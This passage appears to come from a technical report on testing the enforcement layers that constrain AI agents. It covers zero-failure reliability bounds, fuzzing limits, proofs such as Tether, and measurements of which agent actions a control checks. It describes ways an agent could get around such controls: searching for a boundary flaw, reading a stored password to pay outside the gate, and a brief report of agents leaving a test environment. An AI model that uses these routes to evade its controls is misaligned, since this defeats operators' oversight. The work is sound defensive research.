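where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For n = 6,240 the bound is about 0.048%. A kernel with that failure rate would make about 480 wrong decisions in a million requests, yet one campaign in 20 of this size would find none of them.

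| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Time at 1,000 trials a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Under a second |
| 6,240 | 0.048% | 6 seconds |
| 3 million | One in a million | 50 minutes |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 35 days |

Whether one in a million is low enough depends on how busy the agent is. An agent that makes one request a minute makes 525,600 in a year, so the chance of at least one wrong decision in that year is

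1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^525,600 ≈ 41%.

At a failure rate of 0.048%, the same agent would get about 250 wrong decisions a year.

### Trials that repeat each other

A deterministic layer gives the same answer whenever it receives the same request in the same state, so repeating a test adds no evidence. Khan's 30 trials of a budget lock had no violations. If the trials had been independent, this would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 9.5% on the chance of failure, but they were far from independent.

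Requests can also differ without testing anything new. If a kernel rejects every forged token at the same signature check, a thousand forgeries provide little more information than a few. Dobrin and Chmiel's requests included 3,015 forgeries.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups of similar members. With m trials in each group and a correlation ρ between the outcomes within a group, the n trials are worth about

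n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Dobrin and Chmiel list eight classes of attack for one part of their campaign. The table assumes, for illustration, that all 6,240 requests fall evenly into eight classes of 780.

| Correlation within a class | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,240 | 0.048% |
| 0.01 | 710 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 79 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 8 | 31% |

The correction is approximate here, and a campaign with no failures cannot be used to estimate the correlation, because every outcome is the same. Still, even a small correlation makes the bound about nine times as high. Dobrin and Chmiel describe their result as evidence only about the kinds of attack they tested.

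Operations in the same run are also related, because each depends on the state the earlier ones left behind. It is therefore safer to count a run of 200 operations as one trial. At 1,000 operations a second, three billion trials would then take 19 years, instead of the 35 days they would take if each operation counted as a trial.

### Requests that differ from real use

The bound applies to the failure rate on the mix of requests used in the test. The operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Fuzzers are designed to depart from this profile by sending many inputs that are rare in real use.

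A tester can allow for the difference if it is limited. If no kind of request is more than c times as common in real use as in the test, then

failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in the test.

With three million clean trials and c = 50, the bound rises from one in a million to 50 in a million. If some kind of request never appears in the test, no value of c is large enough to give a bound. For example, a generator that never sends NaN could run three million clean trials against the original payment gate, one at a time and without crashes. If one real request in 10,000 had an amount of NaN, the gate would lose its spending limit about once every 10,000 requests.

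The difference can also work in the tester's favor. Suppose the gate crashes during one real request in a million, and the fuzzer has crashed it in 30,000 independent trials without causing a violation. The chance of a violation, given a crash, is then at most about one in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one crash-related violation in ten billion requests. Without injecting crashes, the tester would need about 30 billion trials to reach the same figure. This is a good reason to inject rare faults deliberately, but the test crashes have to resemble real ones, and the agent must not be able to cause crashes itself. If a very large request crashes the gate, the figure of one crash in a million no longer applies. Violations that occur without a crash also need their own bound.

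### An agent that searches

An agent that looks for weaknesses can trigger a flaw far more often than random tests do, because it does not draw its requests at random from a fixed profile. Suppose a layer with a $100 limit wrongly allows a payment of exactly $100.01. A fuzzer that picks amounts at random between $0 and $200, to the nearest cent, sends that amount about once in 20,000 requests. An agent that repeatedly halves the range around the limit can find it in about 15 requests, then send it again whenever the budget allows, causing a failure each time.

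A probability of failure per request therefore means little when the agent is hostile. A more useful measure is how much searching for violations the layer has withstood, and by which methods. A random fuzzing campaign that finds no violations is fair evidence that the layer will hold against an attacker who runs the same fuzzer for a short time, but weak evidence that it will hold against one who reads the layer's source code or learns from its refusals.

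### Very low failure rates

Safety engineers faced the problem of large trial counts decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Its average time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for one failure to 114 years, but they thought such systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten copies.

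Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the bugs that developers have already found and fixed. In one experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and found that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

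The other approach combines several versions of a program and multiplies their failure probabilities. An operator could try the same with two enforcement layers in series, hoping to turn two error rates of one in a million into a combined rate of one in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can justify assuming independence without testing for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would occur if the versions failed independently.

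Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain part of this by noting that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. They reach a similar conclusion to Butler and Finelli about testing, but they start from the tester's beliefs. If the tester begins with no particular belief about the failure rate and then sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

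t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. The chance of another 9,000 is only 10%.

Someone who already has good reason to trust the system can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence comes from that earlier belief. In one simple version of their model, a clean test adds its own length to the estimated median time to failure. A tester who concludes after 1,000 hours without a failure that the median is a million hours must therefore have believed beforehand that it was 999,000 hours.

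A developer's track record rarely provides enough evidence to justify such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n similar projects, the expected chance of success in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, or about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product misses its target.

Their model is less suited to a small kernel because it gives no weight to the possibility that the software has no faults. That matters little for a large control system, but a kernel with a few hundred lines of coded rules could plausibly be correct. A long test with no violations would then raise the tester's confidence that the kernel is correct, by an amount that depends on how likely that seemed before the test.

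According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level, but another part recognizes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

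### Testing faster than real time

An enforcement layer may handle one request a minute in use and a thousand a second in a test. Butler and Finelli considered this kind of speed-up. If each test takes time R, the system receives K inputs per unit of time in use, and its failure probability over a period t may be at most P, the expected time to find a failure at that limit is about

R × K × t / P.

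They worked out the result for a ten-hour period, a limit of one in a billion and a tenth of a second per test.

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

For a layer that receives one request a minute, cutting the test time to a thousandth of a second reduces 1,900 years to 19. Running 1,000 copies in parallel reduces that to about a week. Reaching 95% confidence with no violations takes three times as long, or about three weeks. The 1993 argument that such testing would take too long is therefore much weaker for a small kernel that is easy to copy. Butler and Finelli accepted that slow systems with fast tests were an exception, but considered them outside the scope of a paper on real-time software.

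They also warned that checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than running the program. This is a small problem for the payment gate, whose oracle only adds up payments, and for Cedar, whose formal model supplies the expected answers. But it is a large problem for a rule such as "do not reveal confidential plans" if a person has to judge each message.

Running more tests per second does not make the tests more varied or more like real use, and it does not make two layers fail independently. It also does not reveal failures that take weeks of real operation any sooner, unless the test simulates the clock and everything that builds up over that time.

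Changing the code also weakens the evidence. If the fuzzer finds a bug after two million clean trials and a developer fixes it, those trials tested the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault and could make the system less reliable by any amount. They see no way to regain confidence except by running the new version for a long time.

### Behaviors seen only once

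A campaign that finds no violations can also be used to estimate how much the fuzzer has yet to explore. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method for this from ecology. If an ecologist samples insects in a forest and finds many species only once, the next insect is fairly likely to belong to a new species. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and each distinct behavior, such as a path through the code, corresponds to a species.

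Suppose a fuzzer has sent 100,000 inputs, and 20 of them each showed a behavior that no other input showed. The estimated chance that the next input shows a new behavior is

20 / 100,000 = 0.02%,

so the tester can expect to wait about 5,000 inputs for the next one. To see why this works, pick one of the 100,000 inputs at random and imagine that it had come last. It would have shown something new only if it was one of those 20. This is the Good–Turing estimate.

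The behaviors that appeared exactly twice help to estimate how many are still missing. With f₁ behaviors seen once and f₂ seen twice, the estimate is about f₁² / (2f₂). If the fuzzer has found 500 behaviors in total, 20 of them once and 10 of them twice, about

20² / (2 × 10) = 20

remain, so it has found roughly 96% of those it can reach.

Böhme tested an image library for a week with AFL, a coverage-guided fuzzer, and saw no crashes. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared only once, and the estimate had dropped to about 8 in ten million. These estimates track AFL's progress better than the time since the last discovery, which fell from 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second, even though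 AFL found only about 150 new paths in between.

Böhme treats the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability, because a first violation would itself be a new behavior. He presents it as a partial answer to Hamlet and Taylor, who argued that no amount of fuzzing without a failure justifies any confidence that a program has no vulnerabilities. The zero-failure bound is usually a tighter limit on the chance of a violation. In the example with 100,000 inputs, it is 0.003%, compared with 0.02% for Böhme's estimate. Böhme's estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue fuzzing, because it shows whether the fuzzer is still finding new behavior.

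The estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and it depends on how the tester defines a behavior. For the payment gate, the estimate soon falls to zero if the tester counts only which lines run, but it stays high long after the fuzzer has tested the important cases if the tester counts every exact total in cents.

Coverage-guided fuzzers cause another problem because they adapt as they run. Suppose a fuzzer fails to get past a signature check for a million inputs, then succeeds. Its next 10,000 inputs show 50 new behaviors, once each. If no earlier behavior was seen only once, the estimate over the whole campaign is about 0.005%. Calculated over only the last 10,000 inputs, it is 0.5%, which better reflects what the fuzzer is doing now. Böhme saw a similar jump in the image library. Ten minutes into the campaign, an extrapolation predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7%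 of the program's statements by minute 15, but it reached 83.3%.

Böhme nevertheless found the estimates reasonably accurate on six programs. But *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a study finding that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for coverage-guided fuzzers. A tester who uses one should therefore treat a low estimate with caution, or check it with a separate campaign whose inputs don't depend on earlier results.

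Researchers are still working on this problem. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026) distinguishes the chance that the next test finds a new bug from the chance that it finds anything new, including new coverage. The usual stopping rule uses the chance of finding anything new, although testers mainly care about new bugs. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) estimates how many trials a fuzzer needs to observe the largest difference in resource use between two similar inputs. For an enforcement layer, this could help assess leaks of secrets through response times, but not wrongly allowed actions.

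### The cost of finding the next bug

Longer campaigns give diminishing returns because frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report that in tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

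Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two coverage-guided fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, to measure how much computing power it takes to find more bugs. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took twice as many machines, but each additional bug found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines. If each doubling adds one bug, finding three more bugs takes eight times as many machines, and finding ten more takes about a thousand times as many.

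The study simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded times, so a bug found after eight minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on eight machines. This ignores the overhead of coordinating real machines, which would require more computing resources. The pattern fitted the data closely, but the evidence on actual vulnerabilities comes from only 25 programs and simulated campaigns of one or eight minutes. The pattern may not hold for a campaign of several months on a small kernel, because the kernel could run out of bugs.

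Böhme and Falk also applied the result to attackers. In their example, a company uses a hundred times its usual number of machines for a month, then finds and fixes five new critical bugs. An attacker using the same fuzzer would then need a hundred times as many machines as the company to find up to five more. They estimate that an attacker with only twice the company's machines has at most about a 15% chance of finding a new bug. That looks low, because five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 bugs per doubling. Both figures apply only if the attacker uses the same fuzzer in the same way. A different generator or oracle may quickly find a bug that the original campaign would almost never reach.

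Bugs can survive for a long time even under continuous fuzzing. *Raise or Check?* (October 2026) cites a study by Keller and colleagues of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, which found a median of 324 days between a bug's introduction and its fix. Developers typically fixed bugs within two days of detection, so most of the delay was in finding them. *Raise or Check?* proposes estimating each project's risk daily from its code changes and recent fuzzing results, and running extra sessions when the risk is high. For an enforcement layer, this would mean fuzzing longer after a change to the ledger or the error handlers than after a change to the documentation.

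## What fuzzing leaves untested and what other checks add

No matter how long it runs, a chaos fuzzer cannot find a harmful action that bypasses the enforcement layer, that the policy permits, or that no invariant describes.

### Three gaps

Suppose the repaired payment gate has passed a long fuzzing campaign, but the agent can also run shell commands on a machine that stores the payment service's password. The agent reads the password and pays $500 directly, so the gate never receives a request and its recorded total stays at $0. The campaign could not have found this failure of complete mediation, because the fuzzer sent every payment through the gate. The operator has to fix it outside the gate's code, by making sure that only the gate holds the password. Checking that P ≤ R, where P is the amount actually paid and R is the gate's recorded total, would reveal the payment, but only after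 the money has gone.

A policy can also permit something harmful. Suppose an attacker sends the agent a fake invoice for $95, and the agent submits it to the gate for payment. The total is within the limit and the kill switch is off, so the gate pays, as its policy requires. More fuzzing would only confirm that it does so reliably. Permissions can also allow more than their author intended. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents left a test environment through a service they were permitted to reach.

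If no invariant covers a rule, the gate can break that rule and still pass the test. Suppose the gate may pay only suppliers on an approved list, which it loads from a file at startup. A crash damages the file, the gate loads an empty list, and a programming error makes it treat an empty list as "no restriction". The fuzzer may cause this crash and then record a $20 payment to a recipient who was never on the list. The run still passes, because the four formulas for the gate cover the total, the amounts, repeated payments and the kill switch, but not the recipient. The tester can prevent such omissions by writing an invariant for every rule in the policy, though this doesn't help if the policy itself lacks a rule.

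### Which actions reach the layer

*guardscope*, published in November 2026, measures which of an agent's actions a control checks. The researchers list 15 paths by which an agent can act, such as calling a tool over the network, starting a program or handing a job to a scheduler. They then work out which paths each of eight designs would check, including one design with no control. They also ran 15 test actions on a deployment of each design. The table shows three of them.

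| Where the control sits | Paths it should always check | Test actions it checked | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for network tool calls | 1 of 15 | Network tool calls only | The full request |
| Harness permissions plus that gateway | 5 of 15 | 7 of 15 | Tool name, arguments, session and request |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15 | File paths and network addresses, but not the tool |

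A script replayed the same actions through a real harness each time, without a language model. A sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with the control's log. An action counted as checked if the control made a decision about it, prevented if something else, such as a network filter, blocked it, and bypassed otherwise. Before each measurement, the researchers confirmed that the control refused a forbidden action, because a control that had started but wasn't yet enforcing its policy would have looked as if the agent had bypassed it.

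The main gateway was the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Together with the harness's permissions, it checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting processes and opening direct network connections, went ahead unchecked. Adding the gateway to the permissions gave the operator more information about some requests but did not cover any more paths.

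ActPlane, the kernel control, also checked seven of the 15 actions, but a different seven. It missed every tool call and one direct network message. Combining ActPlane with the harness permissions should therefore cover 14 of the 15, although none of the eight designs does this. ActPlane's result also shows that a control can cover much less than its position allows, because a control checks only the events its developers have connected it to.

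The researchers chose the test actions, so seven in 15 doesn't estimate how many actions a control checks in real use. Those actions also cover only four of the 15 paths, so the researchers derived the results for the other 11 by reasoning. An action counts as checked even if the control made the wrong decision about it. A tester could apply the same method to the payment gate by trying to pay through every available path and looking for payments that the gate never approved.

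### Proof over sequences of any length

A fuzzer whose runs last 200 operations provides no direct evidence about longer runs, but a proof by induction can cover runs of any length. For the repaired gate, R ≤ 100 holds at the start and no single operation can break it, so it holds after any number of operations, provided the running code behaves like the pseudocode.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) applies this kind of argument to agents that run shell commands. Its monitor runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the system calls, and translates them into abstract actions such as read, copy and upload. It holds back network requests until a policy determines whether to keep the file changes and send the requests.

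The monitor also gives each file a confidentiality label, which moves with the data. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report to an outside site. If the agent copies a sensitive server inventory into the report, the report becomes sensitive, and the monitor blocks the same upload command.

They proved in Lean that their policy maintains seven invariants over action sequences of any length. Two keep confidential data away from the agent and from outside hosts. Two protect system files, one prevents the agent from gaining privileges after it reads sensitive or untrusted data, and two restrict which hosts it can contact. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks each step, so the result does not depend on the model's accuracy.

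The Lean policy covered by the proofs is also the one that runs, which is unusual. Cedar's developers, for example, have to compare their Lean model with separate production code. But Sistla and colleagues did not prove that the monitor correctly translates system calls into abstract actions. If the monitor misses a file copy, the destination file keeps a label that is too low, and a correct policy can then allow a forbidden upload.

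They test this translation with a fuzzer that generates a series of file operations and runs it both as a list of abstract actions and as a shell script that carries out the same operations with randomly chosen commands. The policy should reach the same decision and the same labels for both. They also had an AI agent attack the system on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the system as they fixed problems such as missed hard links, which give one file a second name. Proving the policy correct could not have exposed these problems, because they were in the translation.

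Tether blocked all 344 attacks that its developers considered within its scope, and it wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. They had refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks, so it may do worse on new ones. The main results also exclude runs with actions that the monitor cannot fully trace, such as background processes and database queries.

The researchers also excluded attacks that break no rule about where data may go, such as adding malicious code to a file the agent is allowed to edit. They judge that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a language model to interpret the content. These figures give a rough idea of how often the gap left by permissive policies matters for coding agents.

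The proof treats an allowed action and its label update as a single step, so it does not cover a crash between the two. If the monitor saved the copied inventory and crashed before saving the new label, the report would still count as public after a restart. Fault injection could test whether this can happen.

### Checking every state of a small model

Another approach is to list every state that a simplified model can reach. In a model of the repaired gate where every payment is $60, each state is written as (R, P). The model starts at (0, 0). A reservation leads to (60, 0). From there, a payment leads to (60, 60), while a rejection leads back to (0, 0). A crash changes neither number, and the gate refuses a second $60, so there are no other states. All three states satisfy P ≤ R ≤ 100.

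For the original gate, the same search finds the state (0, 60) just after a payment. If the gate then crashes and receives another request, it reaches (0, 120), which breaks the limit. If the checker explores shorter sequences first, the first failing sequence it returns is the shortest and needs no shrinking. However, a model in which every payment is $60 cannot reveal the NaN failure.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) uses this method on Antahkarana, an open-source agent runtime. The model of a governed agent has 273 reachable states, and five invariants hold in all of them. Under these invariants, every tool call needs a token from the enforcement layer, and deleting a record also deletes everything derived from it. The agent must stay within its budget, and it cannot grant itself permission to write or drop an obligation when obligations conflict.

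Soni explains how to link a separate 291-state model of the runtime's core to the running code. Automatic tests replay recorded runs through the model and fail if it rejects one. The model accepted a million synthetic runs and rejected a handmade run that bypassed the control. Monitors also check samples of the live system's behavior.

This link between model and code is weaker than Tether's because it can expose a difference only in a run that someone replays or a monitor samples. The million synthetic runs were designed to be legal, so they are unlikely to include the kind of crash that makes real code depart from the model. Soni acknowledges that a gap between model and code remains and that the results come from the project's own tests.

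### Measuring a fuzzer with planted defects

If a campaign finds no violations, either the layer is sound or the fuzzer is weak. To measure the fuzzer, a tester can plant defects like Canedo's mutants in the safety kernel, one at a time, and count how many the fuzzer finds. Each defective copy should get the same amount of testing as the real kernel. The unmodified kernel must also pass, because otherwise a violation unrelated to the planted defect might be counted as a detection.

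A tester can check what the fuzzer misses by removing protections from the repaired payment gate, which recreates its earlier failures. The tester could delete the check for finite positive amounts, let two requests overlap during the reservation, or move the reservation after the payment. A fuzzer that sends NaN but never overlaps requests or injects crashes would find only the first of these three defects, so the tester would know to add overlapping requests and injected crashes.

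Soni does something similar to show that the model checker can reject a faulty model. The governed-agent model comes with five deliberately broken versions, and the checker caught all five. A tester could plant corresponding defects in real code, as in the table.

| Rule | Defect to plant | What the fuzzer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call needs a token | Skip the token check | Call a tool without a token |
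| The agent stays within its budget | Remove the budget check | Spend past the limit |
| The agent cannot grant itself permission to write | Accept permissions issued by the agent | Issue a permission, then use it |
| Deletion includes derived records | Delete only the original | Store, derive, delete, then read |
| Obligations survive a conflict | Drop one of two conflicting obligations | Create a conflict and check both |

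Finding all five planted defects would be encouraging, but it would give only a rough estimate of the fuzzer's detection rate. By the same calculation as the zero-failure bound, a fuzzer that misses 45% of such defects still has a 5% chance of finding all five. A fuzzer would have to find 59 out of 59 to support a claim that it finds at least 95% of them. Even then, the claim would cover only defects like those planted.

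Larger experiments show that the type of defect matters. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted 1,084 defects in ten systems of cooperating agents and compared three ordinary test suites, one of them random. The best suite scored 71.7% when detection meant noticing a change in tool use, blocked calls or handoffs between agents, but 55.9% when it depended on a forbidden tool call.

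The suites were worst at detecting removed restrictions, scoring 19% to 28%. A test can detect a missing restriction only if it attempts something the restriction should block. The suites tested agents rather than enforcement layers, but the results support generating forbidden requests as well as permitted ones.

Planted bugs may be easier to find than real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. In 16 of the programs, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 planted bugs but none of the 50 known real ones.

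The researchers' explanation is that planted bugs tend to be in code that fuzzers reach easily. The usual injection tool runs the program on a sample input and adds bugs along the path that input takes. Many of these bugs are triggered when just one input value equals a constant. In an enforcement layer, a planted bug such as a missing token check is similarly easy to find, while a real defect might appear only after an expired approval, a policy change and a crash in a particular order.

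Even so, planted defects are useful. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), several studies found that tests that detect more planted defects also tend to detect more real ones. But about 27% of real defects did not match any commonly planted kind. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard methods may plant too many simple arithmetic and logic errors.

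*Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites research in which the bias went the other way, with hand-planted faults making tests look less effective than they were. A fuzzer's score is therefore safer for comparing it with other fuzzers than for estimating how many real bugs it will find.

A tester can make the exercise more realistic by restoring bugs that developers have already fixed. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) instead uses a language model to read the existing tests and write a defect intended to pass them, then runs a larger set of tests to confirm that the defect is real. To test a fuzzer, the model could read its request generator and invariants, then try to write a defect that they would miss.

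### Comparing the four kinds of check

Expert adversarial testers can start from a harmful outcome instead of the layer's interface. An expert asked to get $500 out of the account could look for the stored password, write a series of fake invoices under the limit, or find out what happens to the supplier list after a crash. These attempts address all three gaps, and the expert can change approach after each refusal. But expert testing takes time, and its success depends heavily on who does it.

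An AI attacker is cheaper, but it needs the same freedom to look for ways around the monitor. In the tests of Tether, the attacking agent could not do this because a second model discarded any command outside the monitor's scope.

| Check | What it covers | What it assumes | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Cases that a developer chose | The expected results are correct | The code handles those cases |
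| Chaos fuzzing | Many sequences of requests and faults that reach the layer | The generator can produce dangerous sequences, and the invariants describe the harm | No run in the campaign broke a listed invariant |
| Proof or exhaustive checking | Every sequence or state in a model | The model matches the running code, and its rules are the right ones | Nothing in the model can break the stated rules |
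| Expert adversarial testing | Any part of the system, including routes around the layer and harmful uses of permissions | The testers have enough skill, time and access | These testers did not manage to cause the harm they attempted |
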